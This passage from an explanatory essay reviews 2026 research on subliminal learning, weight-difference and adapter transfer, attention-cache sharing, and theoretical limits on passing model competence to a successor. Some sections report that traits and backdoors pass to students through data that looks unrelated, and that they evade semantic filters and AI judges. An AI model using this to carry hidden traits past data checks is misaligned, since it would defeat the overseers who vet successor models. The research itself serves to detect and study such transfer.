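Several 2026 papers, using different experimental setups, disagree about when subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to the low-rank adapters that most of these experiments train, usually with LoRA. Hadley and Gultepe attribute it to accidental links inside the teacher's network that the student must share. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it without adapters and between models that share very little.

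| Study | Main models | Source of the teacher's trait | Number lists per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, trained to follow instructions | An instruction | 10,000 |
| Hadley and Gultepe | Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions | An instruction or a steering vector | 30,000 |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and OLMo-1B, base models | Fine-tuning | 10,000 |

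Nief and colleagues varied the adapter's rank, which determines its size. As the rank grew, transfer rose and then fell. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it vanished under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. Students trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test included that instruction, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers.

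Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers carry any meaning related to the trait. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and a careful reader could in principle notice this. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should mask meaningful links, but the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental links can carry a trait, though it does not rule out meaningful ones. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got some students based on that model to name the target animal almost every time. A failure in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about what a model can pick up in another.

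Tang and colleagues used families of small models whose training histories are public, so they could vary one shared property at a time. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97% | 35.3 points |
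| Same initial weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance cannot easily explain the weaker results. With different initial weights and order, 5,010 students exceeded every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the gains are small, and the medians leave out the many students that showed no clear effect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often required training the students for so long that they got worse at predicting ordinary text.

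### What could reconcile the results

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) resolves much of the disagreement about adapters. The team used Qwen2.5-7B, as Nief and colleagues had, but tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank. The rise and fall disappeared, and the smallest adapters transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, students with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% under full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

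Repetition did not make up for having fewer distinct lists. Students with large adapters that went through the same 10,000 lists 40 times acquired less of the preference for cats than students that went through 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues hypothesize that a model with many adjustable weights can memorize a small set of lists. With fewer adjustable weights or more lists to fit, it becomes easier for the model to make a single change that accounts for all of them, and a fondness for cats seems to be such a change. If this hypothesis is right, developers who distil from very large sets of outputs cannot rely on full fine-tuning to keep hidden traits out.

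The teachers' traits also differed in strength. When Morgulis and Hewitt instructed teachers to have a trait, animal preferences passed in only one of four models. When they built the traits into the teachers' activations, preferences passed in all four, even under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers, which may also have produced a stronger signal than instructions do. They also measured the probability of the animal's name directly. Feng and colleagues found that this probability shifts before the model's answers do, so measuring it can detect transfer that counting answers would miss.

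Transfer seems to depend on the degree to which the student shares the teacher's structure. Two models trained on similar text may develop some of the same accidental links, even from different initial weights. In OLMo-1B, transfer was slightly greater between models that shared only their training text than between models that shared only their initial weights (a median of 3.4 points against 2.1). This fits the idea that shared text can partly replace shared initial weights, but transfer was still 2.5 points when both differed, and nobody has identified what those models had in common.

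The evidence for transfer between different models looks stronger with on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The students wrote the text they trained on, and it never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities for each next token still covered the word "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer when teacher and student were the same model, and almost eliminated it from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Much of the signal in this setting was therefore related to the trait.

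A teacher's measured preference did not fully predict what it would pass on. Some teachers with similar preferences transferred very different amounts, depending on how their training documents expressed the preference. Models also differed in how well they transmitted traits and how well they acquired them. For instance, Pythia-160M halfway through its training could teach later versions of itself better than it could learn.

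### When a related trait passes instead

A student may acquire a neighbour of the teacher's trait more strongly than the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities, and measured how each student's probability changed for all 30 options in the category:

gain = average over questions of ln(probability after training / probability before)

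If a student's probability of answering "green" rises from 2% to 6%, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.10. In one case, a teacher that preferred emerald raised its student's probability of "green" by more than that of "emerald" on this measure. Some other option gained more than the teacher's preferred one in 678 of 900 cases, across five models and several kinds of training data. In 508 of the 900, an option from the same group, such as another shade of green, gained more than the preferred one. The formula gives larger gains to options that were unlikely to begin with, for the same rise in percentage points, but the pattern persisted when Zhao and Zhong compared the final probabilities instead.

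The links between traits and numbers are not entirely accidental, because related traits leave partly similar traces. Hadley and Gultepe argue that teachers with similar traits, such as a love of lions and a love of tigers, need not produce similar numbers. However, Zhao and Zhong found that the more similarly two preferences shifted the teacher's choice of numbers, the more readily one tended to turn into the other in the student. For students trained on number lists, the correlation was 0.63 for colours but only 0.36 for animals. A reader still could not tell from the numbers which trait produced them.

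Someone checking a successor for one known habit of its predecessor could miss a related habit that had grown more than the known one. Simple tests can also miss such near matches. For example, Nief and colleagues noticed that student models of teachers that preferred wolves often named the wolverine.

### Shuffling, paraphrasing and filtering

Shuffling the teacher's numbers across all its answers keeps the numbers but destroys their order and their connection to particular prompts. This sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that the signal in those models depends on the order of the numbers. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the signal to a small share of positions where teachers with different traits would continue a list differently.

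Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a set of lists with a random draw, weighted only by how often the teacher had started its answers with each number. These artificial lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo-1B. So in Pythia, simple counts of the teacher's first numbers contained much of the trait. Anyone could have made those counts, but would not have known that a slight excess of certain numbers meant "dog".

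Hadley and Gultepe report that paraphrasing also destroys the signal, citing Schrodi and colleagues. This makes sense if the trait depends on the teacher's exact tokens, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the tokens. Paraphrasing is an incomplete safeguard because the model that writes the paraphrases may have traits of its own, and Blank and colleagues found that paraphrasing data could also carry a trait. Paraphrasing might also remove useful tacit knowledge that depends on exact wording, though these experiments did not test that.

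Filtering by meaning is less effective because it removes only what the filter can recognize. Andrew Draganov and colleagues had teacher models with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answer ordinary requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or that was flagged by an AI judge told what to look for. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when they were different from the teacher model. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and AI judges could often identify. This transfer may therefore rely on subtle meaning that the filter missed, unlike the transfer through numbers.

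### Passing on what nobody can state

The teacher in the owl experiment could easily have stated its preference, but neither it nor a reader could have explained how that preference affected its choice of numbers. The student still learned from that effect. The digit experiment is a better example of passing on tacit knowledge, because the student gained a skill from outputs that neither described nor demonstrated it.

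Such data work a little like the directions "second left, then right", which lead to the station only from one particular corner. A student with the teacher's initial weights starts at that corner, but a successor trained from scratch usually does not.

The traits in these experiments are also simple. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge this, according to Nature Asia, and say that further research is needed to show how more complex traits could pass. When Morgulis and Hewitt instructed teachers to hold whole beliefs, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", the beliefs did not pass. Building the beliefs into the teachers' activations raised their probability in the students, but that probability stayed low. Jan Dubiński and colleagues report in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that learned capabilities and backdoors can also transfer, so the effect may not be limited to preferences. But Tang and colleagues,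 who made the most systematic comparison of different models, tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours. Developers therefore have no good evidence yet that unrelated data can carry a complex skill to a successor unlike its predecessor.

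## Moving weights and internal states into a different model

A developer can copy a model's weights like any other file, which nobody can do with a violinist's skill. GPT-J's six billion weights take up about 12 gigabytes at two bytes each. A copy behaves as the original does, even in situations nobody has tested, so a model loses no tacit knowledge as long as the same network keeps running.

Copying a model preserves it without improving it. Developers usually replace a model because they have trained a better one, which is a different network with different weights and often a different number of layers. The old model's weights and internal states may be meaningless in the new network.

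### Two neurons in a different order

Take a network with one input, *x*, and two neurons, the simple units that make up a layer. One neuron multiplies *x* by 1 and the other multiplies it by −1, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network then adds 3 times the first neuron's output to 5 times the second's:

output = 3 × max(0, x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

The output is 6 when *x* is 2, and 10 when *x* is −2. If we swap the two neurons along with their connections, the list of weights changes from (1, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 1, 5, 3), but the output stays the same for every input. The number of possible orders for a layer of 1,000 neurons has 2,568 digits. Nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights arrive at the same order.

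If fine-tuning raises the third weight of the original network from 3 to 4, the network's output for 2 rises from 6 to 8. The same increase in the swapped network's third weight leaves its output for 2 at 6 but raises its output for −2 from 10 to 12. Averaging the weights also fails. Before these changes the two networks compute the same function, but a network with their average weights, (0, 0, 4, 4), outputs zero for every input.

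### Reusing old weights and old fine-tuning

Developers can avoid this problem by starting the successor from the predecessor's weights, provided both have the same architecture. The successor begins as an exact copy. Further training gradually changes it and can weaken skills that the new training data don't exercise. The starting point matters a great deal, since Stanton and colleagues' image networks became near-exact copies of their teachers only when they started close to the teachers' final weights.

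Often the new base model already exists, and developers want to add what the predecessor learned in fine-tuning. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, did this by subtraction and addition:

new model = m_t + (m_s′ − m_s)

The old base model is *m_s*, its fine-tuned version is *m_s′*, and the new base model is *m_t*. The part in brackets, the fine-tuning difference, is how much fine-tuning changed each weight. Adding it requires no training or examples. The table shows the results of adding the difference from Llama 3.0 to the base version of Llama 3.1, using models with 8 billion weights.

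| Test | Old model, fine-tuned | New base model | New base plus old difference | New model, fine-tuned by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1% | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.8% | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 82.4% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.5% | 21.9% | 32.6% | 31.3% |
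| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 64.9% | 66.8% | 65.1% | 72.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.6% | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% |

On five of the six tests, the combined model scored within 1.3 points of the old fine-tuned model. It seems to have acquired most of what the old fine-tuning taught, along with its weakness in competition mathematics. The scores don't show whether the two models get the same questions right. The transfer was probably an easy case, because the two base models scored within two points of each other on every test.

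Transferring old fine-tuning to a new model is less useful when the new model already outperforms the old fine-tuned one. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 separately on three languages and added each resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1. In Turkish, this raised Llama 3.1's score from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. In Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 already did better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, its score fell from 33.0% to 32.3%.

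To test when addition works, the researchers fine-tuned each of five versions of OLMo 2 7B, saved at different points in its training, on the same mathematics problems. The last version scored 65.5% on school mathematics before fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the version just before it raised this to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning the last version directly. Adding the changes from the earliest version lowered it to 19.6%. All five versions came from a single training run, so addition can fail badly even between closely related models.

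Lin and colleagues conclude that the new base model must be capable enough and that its weights must be close enough to the old model's that mixtures of the two also work well. The two-neuron networks fail this second requirement. The two requirements are hard to separate because the strongest versions of OLMo 2 were also saved only a few thousand training steps apart. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because transfer between the third and fourth versions helped in only one direction. The weight difference from the weaker version raised the stronger version's score from 64.5% to 68.6%, while the difference from the stronger version slightly lowered the weaker version's score, from 24.4% to 22.6%.

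Further fine-tuning can repair a bad match. When the last version was given the earliest weight difference, further fine-tuning raised its score from 19.6% to 78.6%, which is higher than fine-tuning that version directly achieved. However, the weight difference came from training on the same mathematics problems, so part of this advantage may reflect more training on them.

### Matching neurons before adding

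If two networks have similar neurons in different orders, developers can reorder the fine-tuning difference to match the second network before adding it. In the two-neuron example, this moves the added 1 from the third weight to the fourth. The swapped network then has the weights (−1, 1, 5, 4), and its outputs are 8 for 2 and 10 for −2, as intended.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, extended this idea to transformers, the type of network used for language models. Let *W₁* be the weights leading into a layer, *W₂* those leading out of it, and *P* a table that reorders its neurons. Replacing *W₁* with *P W₁* and *W₂* with *W₂ Pᵀ* leaves the network's function unchanged, because the second change undoes the first. Transformers need extra care because each attention head has its own neurons, and mixing neurons from different heads does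 change the function. The method therefore has three steps:

1. Match the heads of the old base model to those of the new one, using a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.
2. Match the neurons within each pair of heads, and those in the other layers, by the similarity of their weights.
3. Reorder the fine-tuning difference in the same way and add it to the new base model.

They tested this on two versions of an image model with the same architecture but different training data. The table shows how adding the old difference changed the new model's accuracy, in percentage points.

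| Task | New model before | Difference added as it was | Difference reordered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.0% | −7.6 | +5.0 |
| Textures | 47.5% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| House numbers | 46.0% | −22.0 | +3.6 |

Reordering the neurons prevented the damage but passed on little of the skill. The old model scored well above 95% on satellite images after fine-tuning, so the rise from 49% to 54% closed at most 11% of the gap. The two networks probably differ in more than the order of their neurons. For example, if one recognizes farmland mainly by colour and the other by the shape of the fields, their neurons have no one-to-one match.

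Rinaldi and colleagues believe that some data and better matching could recover most of the loss. When they used ten labelled pictures per class to adjust the strength of the reordered difference in each layer, the gain rose to 10.0 points on satellite images and 10.5 on house numbers.

### Moving adapters between models

An adapter is a compact form of fine-tuning difference, so it too can work less well on a changed base model, as in Heirloom's film-tagging tests. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for exam questions on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the base model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. After every stage, the old adapter worked less well than it had on the original model, but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it worked best after the last, so the amount of further training doesn't by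 itself determine how much the adapter's performance drops.

In another experiment, they combined the old adapter with the change in the base model:

starting adapter = α × (change in the base model) + β × (old adapter)

With α and β both set to 1, accuracy was 35.6% on sorting online posts into 20 topics and 52.4% on exam questions. The best settings found, which nearly doubled the old adapter's strength and reduced the weight of the change in the base model, raised accuracy to 77.2% and 73.4%. Much of what the adapter had learned was therefore still usable, but finding good settings takes labelled examples of the task.

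When developers have enough examples to retrain, the old adapter mainly saves time. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Xu and colleagues reached 91% accuracy in about 8 hours by starting from the combined adapter, compared with 71 hours for a new one. Final accuracy differed much less, averaging 89.9% across six tasks with the combined adapter and 88.8% with a new one. Real upgrades may be harder, because the updates to the base model in this study were made by training a fairly small adapter.

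An adapter built for one architecture won't load into another. In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) try to translate the adapter without training data. For each weight matrix, they find the main directions along which the old and new base models transform their inputs. They then compute the mapping that best aligns the old directions with the new ones and use it to convert the adapter.

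Researchers transferred adapters between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and reported an average relative gain of 0.85% over the base models, close to the 0.98% from adapters trained directly on the new model. But the 16 results in their main table average about 0.67% for transferred adapters and 1.32% for trained ones. Two of the 16 results account for four-fifths of the total gain from transfer.

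These tests can't show much, because the base models could already do the tasks and even direct training usually helped little. Direct training helped most on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, where it improved Llama's accuracy by 7.7%. The converted adapter improved it by only 0.2%, so conversion passed on almost none of the largest gain.

### Passing on the attention cache

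Developers can also pass on a model's internal states. As a model reads a text, its layers compute two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The keys determine which earlier tokens a later token draws on, and the values hold the information it takes from them. The model stores these vectors in its attention cache to avoid recomputing them. A second model that can use this cache can answer questions about the text without reading it.

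Two copies of one model can share a cache directly, but different models usually can't. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) exchanged caches between Qwen3 models of different sizes whose caches have the same shape. With the 8-billion-weight model's cache, the 4-billion-weight model answered 83.5% of school science questions correctly, down from 87.0% with its own. When the larger model used the smaller one's cache, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 39.2%. For two smaller models, accuracy fell to about 24%, roughly the level of guessing.

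Blending the caches worked better. The 4-billion-weight model scored 91.7% with 60% of the larger model's cache and 40% of its own, slightly above either model alone. Blending needed no training. However, Khare reports the best blend for each test, so the method looks somewhat better than it would with a blend chosen in advance.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, instead trained a converter for each pair of models. The converter first learned to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have produced from the same text, by minimizing

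loss = sum over layers and groups of |converted keys − receiver's keys|² + |converted values − receiver's values|²

The researchers then trained the converter further to help the receiver produce correct answers. They tested six pairings of Qwen3 models on six sets of questions. When only the sender saw the question, the converted cache beat a text message in 33 of 36 comparisons, and all three losses were in competition mathematics.

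But the text messages in this test seem to have been poor. With a message from the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the 4-billion-weight one got 20.6% of school science questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing. With a message from Mistral 7B, a smaller sender from another company, it got 75.4% right. Both messages were text, so the limits of language can't explain the difference. When both models saw the question, which is a fairer test of text, the cache did better in 25 of the 36 comparisons. Text did better in all six comparisons on exam questions in many subjects and in five of the six on medical questions.

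The experiment across model families used Mistral 7B as the sender and the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model as the receiver. When only Mistral was given the question, sending the cache worked better than sending text on the three tests that resembled the converter's training data, including competition mathematics (54.4% against 34.6%). Text worked better than the cache on the other three, including medical questions (51.8% against 41.0%). The converter had evidently learned to transfer some kinds of content between the families better than others.

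### Improvement without using the message

A cache may improve a receiver's performance for reasons unrelated to the cache's contents. Chen and colleagues passed a cache between two copies of one model and also showed the receiver the question. The receiver's accuracy on school mathematics was 91.7% with the full cache and 88.3% with only 10 of its 288 groups of keys and values. Ten groups chosen at random did equally well. The receiver could evidently rely on the question itself.

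Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, devised a direct test, which is to replace the message with one about an unrelated question. They separate two quantities:

system gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message

pairing gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with the wrong message

The table compares Cache-to-Cache, an earlier method with a trained converter, with their own method, Draft-KV, on school science questions.

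| Method, sender and receiver | No message | Right message | Wrong message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 39.1% | 54.5% | 54.1% |
| Draft-KV, Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.1% | 93.8% | 38.6% |

Cache-to-Cache has a system gain of 15.4 points but a pairing gain of only 0.4. Almost all the improvement therefore came from adding a trained converter, which would have helped about as much if the sender had been working on something else. The pairing gain was never more than 0.6 points across five combinations of method and test, including a method that uses no trained converter.

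Wu and colleagues did not run this swap on the system that Chen and colleagues built. The objection can't explain that system's results when only the sender saw the question, because the receiver had no other way of knowing what to answer. It could explain part of the improvement in other settings. In one, two senders each read a set of documents, and a receiver then answered questions that required both sets. The receiver gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time with the caches and 35.9% of the time when it read all the documents itself. The converter, unlike the receiver, had trained on questions of this type, so some of the advantage may have come from that training.

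Draft-KV's success depends on what the sender transmits. The sender drafts an answer and passes the draft's keys and values to the receiver. In a version with a smaller sender, Wu and colleagues instead transmitted the keys and values from reading the question, and the pairing gain fell from 45.9 points to 0.2.

### Results without the skill

With Draft-KV, a model with half a billion weights answered school science questions about as well as one with 8 billion, but it had not become good at science. Its weights did not change, and without the sender's cache it scored 40.1% again. A cache from a different question didn't help, though it should have if caches contained the sender's general skill at answering science questions. The useful part of a cache was therefore what the sender had worked out about one particular question.

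The skill is in the sender's weights, which determine how it turns any question into keys and values. A cache contains only the keys and values for one input. A successor that relied on its predecessor's caches would need the predecessor to keep running and to process every new question first.

Saved caches could still serve as detailed notes on documents that the predecessor has read. In Chen and colleagues' tests, they took up 27 to 30 megabytes per message, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for text. People also can't read them, which may be reason enough not to use them. To pass on a skill through internal states, developers would have to train the successor to produce similar states itself on many inputs, which would be distillation with activations in place of answers.

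## What words, examples and weights can carry in principle

Better notes, more data or better conversion might have prevented many of the failures described so far. Others may be unavoidable, because some functions can't be passed on by a particular route, whatever method developers use. Developers can always pass on any competence by copying the weights, but these limits matter when the successor is a different network. Three simple functions show what the limits are.

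### A sparse parity

In one example of a sparse parity function, the input is 100 bits, and the answer is "odd" if ten secret positions contain an odd number of ones and "even" otherwise. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of ten positions, but a predecessor that can name the right set can pass on the whole skill in one sentence: "Count the ones at positions 4, 11, 23 and so on, and say whether the total is odd."

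Examples also contain enough information to identify the set. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives a general bound for a learner that has N candidate functions, one of which is right, and picks any candidate that fits all its examples:

number of examples = (1/ε) × [ln N + ln(1/δ)]

With this many examples, the learner's error rate will be at most ε, except with probability δ. For an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives (30.5 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 700 examples, for the sparse parity. It doesn't count the computation needed to find a candidate that fits, which here could mean checking trillions of sets.

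Neural networks usually learn by gradient training, which follows small improvements. A sparse parity offers almost none, because a guess with nine of the ten positions right agrees with the true function on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with none right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that several kinds of network could still learn parities of up to four positions among 30 bits, in a number of steps close to the theoretical minimum for gradient training on noisy data. But the training required rises steeply with the number of positions. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that one form of gradient training can learn k positions among d bits from roughly d^(k−1) examples. With 100 bits, each extra position multiplies that number by about 100.

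A different method needs only about 100 examples in total. Give each position an unknown that is 1 if the position is secret and 0 if not. Every example then supplies one equation, in arithmetic that keeps track only of odd and even:

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = answer

About 100 independent equations determine the 100 unknowns, and Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves them quickly. So if gradient training fails, the examples may still contain the competence.

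Linear algebra relies on every answer being right. If the predecessor gets a tenth of its answers wrong, a batch of 100 examples is free of errors only about once in 38,000 tries, and the odds worsen exponentially as the number of bits grows. According to Servedio, nobody has an efficient method for the noisy version, and most researchers believe none exists.

### A keyed pseudorandom function

A keyed pseudorandom function combines an input with a secret key and returns an answer that no efficient test can distinguish from a coin toss without the key. Anyone who has the key can compute the answers easily. A predecessor that can report a 128-bit key can pass on the function in a short note containing the key, written as 32 hexadecimal characters, and the name of a published method.

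By the same bound, about 1,900 examples would be enough to pick out the right key, but the only obvious way to find it is to try up to 2^128 keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that fairly small networks can compute such functions, so no efficient method can learn all networks of that kind from their answers, even if the learner chooses the inputs and every answer is correct. The proof depends on assumptions that cryptographers widely accept but nobody has proved, such as that certain systems of noisy equations are hard to solve.

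*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in a dataset into structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract, called epiplexity, and content that looks random to that observer. The outputs of a pseudorandom function look almost entirely random to such an observer without the key, so a successor could train on billions of them and learn nothing that helps it predict the next one.

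### A judgement based on thousands of weak cues

Suppose a model decides whether a story is good by adding up 5,000 cues, each with its own weight:

answer = "good" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀₀₀x₅₀₀₀ > 0

At 8 bits per weight, the full description of this judgement takes 40,000 bits. Its description length, the length of the shortest text from which a reader could reconstruct the function, might be smaller if the weights follow a pattern. Most lists of weights have no such pattern. There are 2^40,000 possible lists but far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one list in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Learned weights are not random and may compress further, but not necessarily to a page of advice.

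Servedio's bound implies that learning this judgement could take about 555,000 examples, but gradient training can make steady progress through them, because a learner with roughly the right weights for the most important cues already gets many stories right. With a parity, a learner that has found nine of the ten secret positions still does no better than chance.

| Function | Secret content | Examples enough in principle | Learning from those examples | Passing on in words |
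|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | 44 bits | 700 | Linear algebra works if all answers are right, but gradient training struggles | One sentence |
| Keyed pseudorandom function | 128 bits | 1,900 | Infeasible on standard assumptions | A short note, if the writer can report the key |
| Weighted judgement | 40,000 bits | 555,000 | Gradient training works | A list of 5,000 numbers |

Text and examples therefore fail on different functions. Some are short to state but hard to learn from their outputs, and others are easy to learn but too long to state usefully. A person could read all 5,000 weights without getting a better sense of what makes a story good, even though a computer could run them as a program.

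### Distilling with access to the network

Developers who replace a model usually still have it, which gives them more than a collection of its answers. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, works out how much this helps. The paper's definition of distillation covers any method that takes a source model f and some sample inputs and produces a model g, of a required kind, that satisfies

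probability that g(x) differs from f(x) ≤ ε

except with probability δ. Here x is a new input drawn in the same way as the samples. An ordinary learner sees only the answers to its samples. Anyone who has f can compute those answers, so distilling is never harder than learning. It is trivial if f is already of the required kind, because the method can return f itself, as when developers copy weights between identical networks. It is impossible if no model of the required kind comes close to f, for instance because the successor is too small.

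Access to the network makes the sparse parity easy to learn. Flipping one bit of an input changes the network's answer only if that position is in the secret set, so 101 questions reveal the whole set. Boix-Adserà describes a known result that extends this to any function that depends on only k of d bits. When k is 10 and d is 100, a few thousand questions are enough, while the conjectured minimum for learning from noisy examples is around 10^20 steps (both figures leave out constant factors). This is a good reason to keep a predecessor running until its successor is proven, because stored answers may not replace asking new questions. Access to the network wouldn't help with a pseudorandom function, which is hard to learn even by asking questions.

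A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests, such as "Is bit 8 on?" and then "Is bit 31 on?" A network may behave exactly like such a tree without containing one that anybody can read. Writing out the smallest tree that matches the network is computationally hard in general, even for someone who can query it on any input.

Boix-Adserà gets around this by reading the network's activations, on the assumption that they represent each step of the tree linearly. For every path from the top of the tree, such as "bit 8 on and bit 31 off", some fixed weighted sum of the activations must reveal whether an input meets the conditions:

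w · φ(x) = 1 if x meets every condition on the path, and 0 otherwise

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for input x, and w is the list of weights in the sum, which must not be too large. The method then has three steps:

1. Use a probe to test which single conditions the activations represent in this way.
2. Add one more condition to each path that passes, test again, and discard the failures.
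3. Assemble the surviving paths into the tree that agrees with the network most often.

The search stays manageable because activations can represent only a limited number of paths with small weights. If the assumption holds and all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows moderately with the size of the problem. For other input distributions, it can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

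Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks that had learned random trees over 100 bits. For the deepest trees, with five levels, the extracted versions were correct on 97% to 100% of inputs. The method tested about 540,000 of 2.5 billion paths. When it kept ten candidates at each step instead of 1,000, accuracy fell to between 69% and 81%.

This is the clearest case of an outsider putting a network's tacit competence into explicit form, but it probably wouldn't work for a whole language model. Boix-Adserà thinks decision trees are almost certainly inadequate for that because language models memorize so much. He suggests that a large memory with a small program might be a better target.

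Another of the paper's theorems shows that ln(1/δ)/ε sample inputs are enough, however complicated the source is, if the required kind of model can match the source to any desired accuracy. For an error rate (ε) of 5% and a chance of failure (δ) of 1%, that is 93 samples, compared with the 555,000 examples for learning the weighted judgement. The theorem ignores computing time. If the successor can only approximate its predecessor, the number of samples needed grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of possible inputs. The definition also covers only inputs like the samples, so it does not guarantee fidelity in new kinds of situation. Boix-Adserà lists that as an open problem.

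### How much fits in a note or an adapter

A 300-character note, the limit in Liu's games, holds at most 2,400 bits at 8 bits a character. The 35-megabyte adapter from the film-tagging tests holds about 280 million bits, over 100,000 times as many. The note has room for the ten secret positions or the 128-bit key, but the weights of the 5,000 cues would take 17 notes even if every character carried 8 bits. English prose carries far fewer bits per character, because readers can predict many of its letters.

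File size exaggerates the capacity of an adapter as well, since training can't set every bit of every weight independently. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured what adapters can actually store. They trained adapters on random sequences of 64 tokens, each token chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and a model can't predict it except by memorizing it. With p for the probability that the trained model gives to the whole sequence,

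memorized bits = 704 − log₂(1/p), or zero if this is negative

If the probability rises to 2^−100, for example, the adapter has stored 604 bits about that sequence. The researchers increased the number of sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising, then divided that total by the number of weights in the adapter.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the smallest model that could perfectly memorize a set of random facts. They also cite a 2025 estimate that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li made using invented biographies. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) introduced the method that Tan and colleagues adapted, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar one to random labels.

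| Study | What the model memorized | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | about 2 |
| *How much do language models memorize?* | Random sequences | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights of a small model | Random sequences | 3.95 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |

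The estimates vary with the set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure falls from 2 bits per weight to 1 if the model sees each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. In Tan and colleagues' tests, adapters of about the same size stored 3.06 bits per weight in the components that process each token separately, but 2.03 in those that carry information between tokens. Basareh and colleagues' figure is for their six largest sets of facts and includes every weight. They also report that the network's width needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of facts, but they gave every person or place its own vector, and those vectors made up 99% of the weights in the largest test.

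If the film-tagging adapter uses 16 bits per weight, it has 17.5 million weights. At 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight, it could store about 35 to 60 million bits, which is well below its file size but more than 10,000 times the note's limit.

### Why capacity is a ceiling

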